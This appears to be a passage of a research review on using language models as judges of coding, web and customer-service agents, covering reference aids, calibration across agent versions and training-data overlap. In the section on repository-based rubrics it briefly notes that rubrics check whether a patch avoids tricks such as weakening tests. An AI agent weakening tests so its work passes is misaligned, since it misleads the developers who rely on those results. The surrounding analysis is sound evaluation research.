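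Telling a judge to act as an expert does not give it an expert's knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a judge agreed with dietitians' preferences 64% of the time, while dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For mental-health experts, the figures were 60% and 72%. Adding an expert persona to the prompt raised the judge's agreement by only about four points.

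A reference answer can also make up for a human grader's lack of expertise. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded a model's answers to legal questions. They did not need specialist legal training because they had the official answers and the relevant documents, and they agreed with each other at κ = 0.88. An LLM judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of the answers. It accepted 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes for giving too little detail.

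Developers can try to prevent such rejections through the judge's instructions. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, three judges see a reference solution but are told to credit legally sound departures from it. For each case they also grade three control answers: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a repetition of the facts. A developer could use the same controls in any domain that has references, without collecting human verdicts. A judge that gives a high score to the solution to a different case is not using the reference properly.

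### Hidden tests that the judge reads but does not run

For software repairs, the hidden tests should be the most informative aid because they define what counts as correct. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed these tests to a judge, Claude 3 Opus, without running them. The judge read an agent's patch to a SWE-bench Lite problem, the full functions that the patch changed, and one test at a time, and predicted whether each test would pass. If it expected every test to pass, the system predicted that the whole build would succeed.

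On individual tests, the judge's accuracy was 84.8% and its F1 score was 91.6%. But about 85% of the tests passed, so a judge that always predicted a pass would have scored about 85% and 92%. Claude identified only about 10% of the failing tests, even with the help of a rule that counted low-confidence predictions on long tests as failures. Yadavally and colleagues chose that rule after comparing confidence scores with the true outcomes, so this was not strict zero-shot use.

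For whole builds, accuracy was 71.4% and F1 was 82.1%. The 84.8% that the abstract gives for builds is the accuracy on individual tests. Yadavally and colleagues conclude that tests are a better reference than the developers' patch, for which F1 was at most 59.1%. But the two F1 scores are not comparable, because F1 rises with the share of builds that succeed. The published figures imply that this share was about 69% in the test-by-test experiment and only 31% in the others. The Youden index J, calculated here from the same figures, does not depend on that share.

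| What the judge saw besides the patch | F1 | F1 if it accepted everything | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | 47.0 | 48 | 0.01 |
| The issue and hints on how to solve it | 49.6 | 48 | 0.12 |
| All the hidden tests together | 48.8 | 48 | 0.05 |
| The hidden tests, one at a time | 82.1 | 82 | 0.14 |
| The developers' patch | 59.1 | 48 | 0.39 |

By this measure, the developers' patch helped far more than the tests. The comparison is tentative, because the different success rates suggest that the experiments defined a successful build differently. A plausible explanation for the result is that the judge, to predict a test's outcome, has to work out what the program will do with a particular input, which is difficult without running it. Comparing two patches may require much less of this reasoning.

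### Reference patches and valid alternatives

A reference patch shows only one way to fix a problem. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied how judges use reference patches when grading repairs to 230 security vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. The judge saw the candidate patch, the developers' patch and a description of the vulnerability. Security experts had removed unrelated changes from the developers' patches by hand. The researchers checked the verdicts by attacking each repaired program and then running ordinary tests of its functions.

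GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each judged patches written by three models, and their verdicts matched the test results 76% to 81% of the time. A judge that rejected every patch would have matched the results 77% to 81% of the time, because only 43 to 52 of each model's 230 patches passed the tests. Wei and colleagues consider the two judges' agreement with the tests good enough for a cheap substitute when approximate results will do.

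In the published counts, the judges accepted 27% to 48% of the working patches and 9% to 15% of the failed ones, which gives a J of 0.18 to 0.35. They could tell working patches from failed ones to some extent, but they rejected more than half of the working ones in every comparison.

Wei and colleagues say that the judges occasionally reject valid patches, typically ones that look different from the developers' fix but achieve the same security goal. How the task was framed may have contributed, since they describe it as deciding whether a patch is equivalent to the reference, and a patch can work without being equivalent.

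The judges also accepted patches that could not run. One approved a patch for Grafana, a program for displaying data, because it built the database connection more safely. But the patch used an undefined name, so the program would not compile.

### Rubrics that people have corrected

A rubric can state what any valid fix must do without requiring the exact code in the reference. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the known fix. Each draft gave the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer then corrected the draft and another checked the corrections.

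In one example, a program reads a variable that has no starting value. The rubric requires the fix to set the variable to a particular default, do so in the class definition, and not work around the problem in the test.

Developers changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting text. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31, made 10 less dependent on the known fix and corrected factual errors in nine. The median change was 14% of the draft's length.

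The researchers then tested the judge on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Every patch had passed the test that exposed its bug, so the judge had to find faults which that test had missed. Three of the researchers labelled each patch and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table compares the judge's verdicts with that consensus. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

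| What the judge saw | κ, all 115 patches | κ, 81 patches with unanimous labels | Valid patches accepted (%) | Invalid patches accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93 | 31 |
| Uncorrected draft | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66 | 27 |
| Model-written rubric without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82 | 49 |
| The known fix | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84 | 41 |

On all 115 patches, the uncorrected draft was no better than the known fix. The human corrections produced the improvement, mainly by stopping the judge from rejecting valid alternatives.

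However, the people who labelled the patches used the same corrected rubrics as the judge. The high agreement therefore shows that the judge applied the rubrics much as people did, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics were right. Using the same rubrics for the labels also gives the corrected rubric an advantage over the alternatives in the table. Sharing a rubric also makes people agree more with one another. In a pilot study, three raters who wrote their own rubrics reached a κ of 0.31, while three new raters who shared rubrics reached 0.66.

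Some of the requirements cover more than whether the bug is fixed. In a larger set of 504 patches that passed the test, the judge rejected 219, about 61% of them mainly because they breached a specific requirement, often one about style or design. Such a judge might predict maintainers' decisions better than test results do.

### Rubrics written from the repository

Raghavendra and colleagues, at Scale AI, use neither the human corrections nor the known fix. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a rubric for the issue. It can read the code and the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the developers' patch or the project's history. A typical rubric has about 20 criteria, covering where the patch makes changes, whether it meets the issue's requirements, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and how the program will behave when it runs.

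GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met (s_i = 1) or not met (s_i = 0). Each criterion has a weight w_i from 1 to 3, and the patch's score is:

S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

If a patch meets two criteria with weights 3 and 2 but fails one with weight 1, it scores 5/6, or 0.83.

The researchers used these scores to choose among 16 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of problems that the chosen patch solved, for attempts by two models.

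| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Judge sees only the issue and the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch that an agent wrote | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Rubric written without the repository | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Rubric written from the repository | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect chooser | 51.4 | 65.6 |

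Judging with a repository-based rubric scored 3.5 points higher than judging without a rubric for one model and 4.0 points higher for the other. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither gain is conclusive alone, although all the methods chose among the same patches and the rubric did better with both models. Access to the repository accounted for 4.0 points with one model and 1.4 with the other. With that access, the agent can name the class that needs a new method instead of writing a vague criterion such as "changes the right part of the parser".

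The rubric's quality mattered more than the strength of the model that applied it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, applying the rubrics with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting instead of GPT-5-mini raised the result from 52.6% to 55.0%. Using rubrics written by Qwen3-32B instead of a frontier model lowered it from about 54% to 43%.

So the model that writes the rubric now needs most of the knowledge that the grading model would otherwise need. Sonnet 4.5 is a much stronger programmer than the two models whose patches it helped to judge, and it may have memorised some of the fixes, which would then act as a hidden reference. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent can write a good rubric for an issue it could not fix.

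These rubrics can also be too strict. The developers' own patches, which all pass the tests, averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because they pointed to unusual inputs that the patch did not handle. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, often because they demanded one particular solution.

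### Which aids are compatible with strict zero-shot use

An evaluator can use any of these aids and still be strictly zero-shot, because none of them has to include labelled examples. But they add very different amounts of knowledge about the item, and the table ranks them from least to most.

| Aid | What it adds | Compatible with strict zero-shot use? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | No new facts | Yes |
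| General criteria, as in the LLM-as-a-Verifier prompt | The standard to apply | Yes, if nobody used target labels to choose the wording |
| Rubric written by a model from the task alone | The writer's own knowledge | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rubric written from the repository | Facts about the project | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reference answer or patch | One correct solution | Borderline; report separately |
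| Rubric drawn from a known fix and corrected by people | A correct solution and expert judgement about alternatives | Borderline; report separately |
| Hidden tests | The standard that determines the label | Borderline at best; running them gives the label itself |

Researchers can also break the zero-shot condition when they develop an aid. Shi and colleagues designed their rubric template after studying disagreements over 52 labelled patches for the same general kind of bug, so their results are not strictly zero-shot, even though the judge saw no labelled patches.

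An aid that contains more knowledge does not always help more, as with the judge that read the hidden tests. It may also be unavailable when a developer needs it. Benchmarks have reference patches and hidden tests because somebody has already solved the problems. When an agent works on a new issue, usually only the first four aids in the table are available, unless an expert writes a reference or corrects a rubric for that issue. This effort is worthwhile when many patches for the same bug need grading, as in Google's tests of its repair agent, but much less so when each issue has only one patch.

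## Judges calibrated on one agent and used on the next

Developers often grade a new version of a coding agent with the same judge they used for the old one. Only the agent has changed, which is a much smaller change than moving to a new domain.

A developer can estimate an agent's success rate with a judge that makes mistakes, provided they know how common the mistakes are. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches, 40% of failed ones, and 70% of all patches from a new agent. The agent's success rate p must satisfy 0.7 = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), so p is 60%. Calibrating a judge here means measuring its two acceptance rates on labelled outputs and using them to correct its results. Labels are expensive, so developers may want to measure the rates on one agent and reuse them for the next.

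### The argument for reusing a calibration

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. If the judge accepts a share y of an agent's outputs, the estimated success rate is:

p = (y − FPR) / J

FPR is the false acceptance rate and J is the Youden index. Without the correction, a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of failed ones will overrate every agent that succeeds less than 75% of the time and underrate every agent that succeeds more often.

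The correction assumes invariance, meaning that the judge accepts correct outputs at the same rate in the labelled set and the new set, and accepts failed outputs at the same rate in both. If this holds, the estimate stays unbiased even when the new agent succeeds far more often than the old one. Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that several other corrections become biased under such a shift. The correction therefore has an advantage for a developer who wants to collect labels once and use them for years.

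Lee and colleagues' main test on real data does not check whether a judge's error rates stay the same across models. They used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. For each of six chatbots, they calibrated the judge on a random 10% of its comparisons and tested the correction on the other 90%. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the calibration labels always came from the chatbot being tested. They acknowledge that the length or style of the answers could change a judge's error rates, and they suggest calibrating separately for short and long answers.

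They also compare calibration with using the same labels to measure the agent directly. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs needs a J above about 0.71 before calibration gives the more precise estimate, even with unlimited unlabelled outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier chat benchmark. The main reason to calibrate a weaker judge is therefore that a developer might reuse the calibration on the next agent.

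### Error rates across 35 coding agents

Li's comparison of 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified tests the invariance assumption directly. All the agents ran on mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework in which a language model types commands, but they used different models and settings. The judges were general-purpose models that were given only the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and returned a short reason, a verdict and a probability.

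Li planned to use four judges, each grading 8,750 patches. An outage stopped Claude Opus 5.5 after 7,653 verdicts, so the main analysis uses the other three judges on the 8,743 patches they all graded. The outage came before Li had read any of the SWE-bench verdicts, so the results could not have influenced the decision to leave Claude out.

The table gives medians across the 35 agents. The last column is calculated from those medians.

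| Judge | Failed patches accepted (%) | Range across agents (%) | Passing patches rejected (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 7.5–95.0 | 9.6 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0 | 9.5–90.0 | 13.1 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0 | 2.0–69.0 | 22.2 | 0.38 |

Two of the judges accept about two thirds of a typical agent's failed patches. Acceptance rates vary very widely between agents, but this could partly reflect which issues each agent failed. Li therefore compared patches for the same issue with the same test result, and shuffled the verdicts among the agents that wrote those patches. For all three judges, none of the 9,999 shuffles produced differences between agents as large as the real ones.

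### Why stronger agents' failures pass more often

False acceptance rises with the agent's ability. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its false acceptance rate, adjusted for the issues it failed, averaged 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' passing patches, but this rate rose more slowly, so J fell as the agents improved. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that stronger writers' solutions in mathematics were harder to judge.

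Li later repeated the analysis with eight agents built on OpenHands, a different framework, and found a correlation of 0.94. The issues were the same, so this is evidence that the pattern holds for other agents, but not that it holds for other tasks.

Flawed tests could produce such a pattern if they wrongly failed more patches by strong agents, since the judges would then be right to accept those patches. Li gave GPT-5.5 the developers' fix and tests and had it review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It rated 41 of them (23%) correct, but this share did not rise with the agent's success rate. The check is limited because GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges, and no person has yet reviewed the patches.

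Li also tested whether agents' closing messages mislead the judges, as those of some customer-service agents seem to. The judges graded patches by 21 agents on 100 issues, with and without the closing message. Adding the message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, none distinguishable from zero. The cause remains unknown, though weaker agents may leave more obvious faults in their patches.

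### Web agents and a pattern that reverses

To see whether the results hold outside coding, Li reanalysed the web-agent traces in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). *AgentRewardBench* contains 1,302 traces from agents running on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to office software. Six experts on web agents labelled each trace as a success or a failure and noted unwanted side effects and pointless repetition.

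Expert labels matter here because the benchmarks' own automatic rules identified only 56% of the successes. The 12 LLM judges that Lù and colleagues tested identified between 72% and 90%, but at least 30% of the traces each judge accepted had failed. GPT-4o had the best overall precision. On basic office tasks, 95% of the traces it accepted had succeeded, compared with 63% on more complex ones. But precision depends on how often agents succeed, so this gap does not show that GPT-4o judges basic tasks better.

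Li used 1,106 of the traces and 15 evaluators, including the automatic rules. All 15 accepted failed traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, with an average difference of 5.0 points. They accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, 6.7 points less often. The statistical evidence is weaker than for code, since only five of the 14 LLM-based evaluators made errors that clearly depended on the agent after Li corrected for the number of tests.

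The LLM judges were also less likely to accept failures on tasks that no other agent had solved (12%) than on tasks that at least one other agent had solved (23% to 26%). This may be because failures on solvable tasks are often near misses that look like successes.

Before reading the coding verdicts, Li predicted that the same would happen on SWE-bench, but the opposite happened. Li estimated that the judges were 38 to 48 points less likely to accept a failed patch if all the other agents had solved the issue than if none had. A developer who used the web-agent results to adjust for solvability would therefore have made the coding results worse.

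### A judge that penalised a habit

The third dataset comes from tau-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Its reward depends on whether the agent leaves the company's database in the right state. Li used 155 tasks that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each attempted four times. All four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, graded the resulting 1,240 conversations.

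In retail, Claude succeeded in 71% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. Three judges also favoured Claude, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). A developer who relied on that judge would have confidently chosen the agent that succeeded less often.

The reason seems to be a rule in the company policy that agents should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, about seven times on average in successful retail ones. GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. Breaking the rule does not affect the reward, but Li prompted the judges to check that the agent had followed the policy.

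GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about 111 of them. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. Li's figures imply that it rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted those 111 conversations, its rejection rate for Claude would have been about 61%, so its use of this rule could account for the whole difference. GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the reward does, and a more capable judge with the same prompt might too.

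GPT-6 Sol's error rates on code and on conversations differ so much that a calibration from one domain would be useless in the other. On a typical coding agent's patches, it accepted 40% of those that failed and rejected 22% of those that passed. On conversations, it accepted only 7% of the failed ones and rejected 79% of the successful ones.

### Two formulas for the error

Judges with such uneven errors can still rank agents fairly well. On SWE-bench, each judge's ranking of the 35 agents had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the tests. But a developer usually needs to know whether a new version is better than the last one, and the two often perform similarly.

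Let D be the true difference between the two versions' success rates, and let J be the judge's Youden index on the old version. If the judge had the same error rates for both, the judged difference would be J · D. Let d be the agent-dependent part, which is how much more often the judge accepts the new version's outputs than it would with its old error rates. Then:

judged difference = J · D + d

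naive error = (J · D + d) − D = d − (1 − J)D

Reusing the old calibration means dividing the judged difference by J:

corrected difference = (J · D + d) / J = D + d/J

error after reusing the old calibration = d/J

The judge that accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of failed ones has J = 0.5. If the old version solves 60% of its tasks and the new one 62%, D is 2 points. With unchanged error rates, the judge would accept 70% of the old version's patches and 71% of the new version's. If it instead accepts 75% of the new version's patches because their faults are harder to spot, d is 4 points.

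| | Estimated improvement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 2 points | – |
| Judge without correction | 5 points | 3 points |
| Judge with the old calibration | 10 points | 8 points |

The uncorrected judge shrinks the true difference by one point, which offsets part of the four-point bias. The correction removes the shrinkage but doubles the bias. The correction would be exact if d were zero. It can also help when the true difference is large. With D at 30 points and d still at 4, the uncorrected judge would be wrong by 11 points and the corrected one by 8.

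### How much worse the old calibration made the results

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive or closely related agent versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in the same framework. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons, and Li detected an agent-dependent part in 32 of them. If each judge had treated all agents alike, about 1% of the comparisons would have shown one.

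The judges tended to favour the newer version. The agent-dependent part of their error averaged +6.8 points, while the overall error averaged +2.8, so shrinkage offset about four points of bias. In eight comparisons, the judge's results indicated a clear improvement but the test results did not. For example, one updated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points below its predecessor on the tests, but 8.0 and 9.6 points above it with two of the judges. No judge reversed a clear difference on SWE-bench, and six of the eight upgrades scored higher on the tests, so some may be real improvements.

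Li then corrected each new version's result with the error rates from the old version. The average size of the error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the error grew in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The formula predicts an increase of roughly this size, since 6.8 points divided by a J of 0.3 is about 23.

| Agents | Average error without correction (points) | Average error with another agent's calibration (points) |
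|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Web | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Customer service, airline | about 7 | 28 |
| Customer service, retail | about 11 | 46 |

The correction also divides random errors by J, so a small part of the increase is noise. In simulations of coding judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, reusing a calibration multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varies between judges. On the patches that all four judges had graded, Claude Opus 5.5's average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

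Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. With a shared calibration, the estimated deficit grew to 33.0 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models' J values did not differ detectably. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labels for the new model's outputs, which removes much of the labelling effort saved by reusing a calibration.

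### Labelling a small sample from both agents

The safer method is to choose some tasks at random, obtain the true outcomes for both versions on those tasks, and use the judge only to make the estimate more precise. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For a comparison of two versions, the estimate is:

estimate = D_s + w (V_all − V_s)

D_s is the true difference on the labelled sample, V_s is the judged difference on the same sample, and V_all is the judged difference on all tasks. The weight w sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. Suppose the new version is 6 points better on 80 labelled tasks, while the judge scores it 10 points ahead on those tasks and 8 points ahead on all tasks. With w = 0.25, the estimate is 6 + 0.25 × (8 − 10) = 5.5 points.

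Because the sample is random, the term in brackets averages zero for a fixed w, no matter how much the judge's errors depend on the agent, so the judge cannot bias the estimate. When the judge's verdicts contain little information, the best w is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

On SWE-bench, with 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the average 95% interval only from 14.9 points to 14.2, or about 5%. The reduction on web agents was 13%. Giving the judge its full weight (w = 1) on SWE-bench widened the interval to 19.8 points. With very small samples, choosing w from the same few labels makes the intervals too narrow. With 20 coding tasks, they contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, and Li suggests at least 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

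*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* explains why better statistics cannot raise these savings much. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many unlabelled outputs it grades. This bound applies to unbiased estimates from randomly chosen labels. A judge can save more than half when checking is much easier than solving or when the evaluated model is weak. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, judges giving yes-or-no verdicts could do so only when they were leading models grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

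Li's coding judges fell far short of the limit. On average, they multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.13 when estimating one agent's success rate and by 1.08 when estimating the difference between two versions. Comparisons gain less because two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues. Only the issues where their results differ indicate which version is better, and the judge's mistakes on both versions add noise.

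Close comparisons therefore need many labels, with or without a judge. Li considers a set of 300 tasks on which two versions get different results a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on that set, a developer would need to label about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with one as informative as a typical web-agent judge. To draw the same conclusion about future tasks, the developer would need 778 labels without the judge or 613 with it, both more than the set contains.

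The judge can remain strictly zero-shot under this method, but the comparison requires labels from the target domain. For software repairs, tests can supply them. In domains where each label takes an expert's time, Li recommends using the judge to decide which comparisons are worth labelling and basing the release decision on the labelled sample.

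## Telling transfer from overlap with training data

A judge may do well in a new domain because its skill transferred or because its training data overlapped with the test. Overlap is any earlier exposure to the questions, answers, labels or answer-writers in a test. The strict zero-shot condition can't distinguish these explanations, because it rules out only labelled examples that developers supply on purpose. Much of the overlap occurs during general training, on text that developers rarely publish.

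Four kinds of overlap can affect an evaluator's results: the test repeats questions from the training data, the evaluator recalls the solutions, the task itself gives the solution away, or the evaluator is related to the model that wrote the answers. A check that detects one kind can easily miss another.

### Repeated questions

The simplest overlap is a test question that also appears in the training data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes 8-gram matches, which are runs of eight consecutive words that occur in both places. If a test asks, "How many prime numbers are there between one and one hundred?", a program looking for these matches would flag a training example that asks the same about one and fifty, because the two questions share two such runs, even though their answers differ. It would miss the rewording "Count the primes below 100", which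 shares none.

Benchmark examples often appear in models' training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) cites one audit that flagged over 90% of the examples in some of GPT-3's benchmarks, and another that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. Data for training evaluators can also contain test questions. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) reports that UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with AI-rated answers, takes some of its instructions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

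Having seen a test question in training helps a judge less than it helps a model that has to answer the question, because the response to be graded may still be new. It can help indirectly if the judge has learned the answer. Most of the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested agreed more with experts on questions the judges could answer themselves, so a memorised answer could raise a judge's score without making it better at judging.

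### Recalled solutions

A judge's training data may well include the correct solutions to SWE-bench issues, since the issues and their fixes come from popular open-source projects and have been public for years. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested models for memorisation by giving them too little information to work out the answers. In one task, a model is given only the issue and the project's name, and must give the path of a file that needs fixing. In another, it is given a file missing the functions that the real fix changed, and must write those functions without being given their names or specifications.

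Models named a correct file for up to 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of those from projects outside SWE-bench. When they rewrote the missing functions, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in their code matched the real fix, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks. The outside projects included pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, so the models had probably seen plenty of their code too.

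The 53% shows that a model can often find the file without having memorised the fix. Issues contain error messages and import statements, from which anyone who knows pandas well could make a good guess. Only the gap between the two figures suggests that the model memorised SWE-bench in particular, and part of that gap could arise because files are easier to guess in some projects.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised the fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question each model about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models could reproduce the accepted patch or exact details of the task for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's ID. After these tests, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI urged other developers to join it in no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

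OpenAI gives examples but no rates. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue piece by piece and note any correct details the model added. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems in Verified, and produced parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure appears to include correct file and function names, which a model could know from general familiarity with the project. The 18% is much harder to explain unless the model had seen the fix.

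### A reference hidden in the judge's weights

These experiments tested whether models could recall solutions, not how well they judged, but developers use the same models as judges. A judge that has memorised the accepted patch can compare a new patch with it instead of checking whether the new patch solves the issue. Because the prompt contains no reference, researchers would then report the result as reference-free verification, even though the judge relied partly on the memorised patch.

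The difference can be large. In the experiments by Yadavally and colleagues, showing the judge the developers' patch went with a Youden index J of 0.39, compared with 0.01 when it saw only the issue and the new patch. Suppose a similar judge remembers the fix for 18% of the issues and does as well on those as if the fix were in the prompt. If correct and failed patches are spread evenly across the issues, its overall J would be:

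0.18 × 0.39 + 0.82 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

Nearly all of this J would come from memory, so it would disappear on new issues. The calculation is only illustrative, because a model may be able to recite a fix when questioned at length but not use it while judging, or may use it while judging but be unable to recite it.

Memory can also help a judge predict the results of flawed tests, such as the one that requires the unmentioned name `get_annotation`. A judge that remembers the accepted patch can tell that a fix with another name will fail. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 use such knowledge while writing code. In its reasoning, the model recalled that an `edit_only` parameter had been added to the Django web framework around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, although the issue did not.

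In other cases, a remembered patch may lower a judge's score. The judge might reject valid alternatives to that patch, as the judges in PATCHEVAL did when they had a reference patch, but the cause would not be visible in its prompt.

### Solutions given away in the task

Sometimes the material the judge reads contains the solution. The person who reports a bug may suggest a fix, or somebody may post one in the comments. In an early manual check of SWE-bench, researchers found this kind of leak behind 32.67% of the patches they examined. A judge can benefit from such a leak even if it never saw the issue in training. Its verdicts on these issues therefore belong with the results for judging with a reference, although this situation is realistic, since programmers' bug reports often suggest fixes.

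Judges that explore a repository can find solutions there as well as in their training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the packaged copies of projects in SWE-bench contained later changes, including the fix, and that the newer SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. After another team blocked the leaks in Pro, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs would not produce such an imbalance, but the team also revised 102 tasks, which may account for some of the changes. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this risk by withholding the project's history from the agent that wrote their rubrics.

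Switching to a newer benchmark can reduce overlap with training data but introduce other problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro because models recalled much less of it, and none could reproduce a complete patch word for word. It later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A judge scored against those tests would benefit less from recall, but the labels used to score it would be less reliable.

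### Kinship between judge and answer-writer

A judge can also be related to the model whose answers it scores. Developers often train a student model on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a closely related one then judges the student, it may favour the style that the student copied from the stronger model. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage.

To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, producing three students, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used versions of both models without instruction training, so the students would not already have picked up another model's habits. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on 1,305 questions from two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

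Write WR(i, j) for the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. For two teachers i and j, the preference leakage score is:

A(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

score = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i) }

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 45% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 30% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 37.5%, and its win rate when its own teacher judges is 20% higher than that average. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 70% when Gemini judges and 55% when GPT-4o judges. Its average is 62.5%, and its win rate when its own teacher judges is 12% higher. The score is the mean of these two relative differences, 16%, rather than a difference in percentage points.

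The table gives the average over the two benchmarks.

| Pair of teachers, each also a judge | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also judged their own students, but the score for this pair was close to zero. Perhaps these two models have similar preferences, which would cancel out because the score compares one judge with the other.

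For the pair in the first row, with Mistral students, Li and colleagues also varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship between judge and writer of the training answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 8.9 |
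| Same family, different series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 2.8 |

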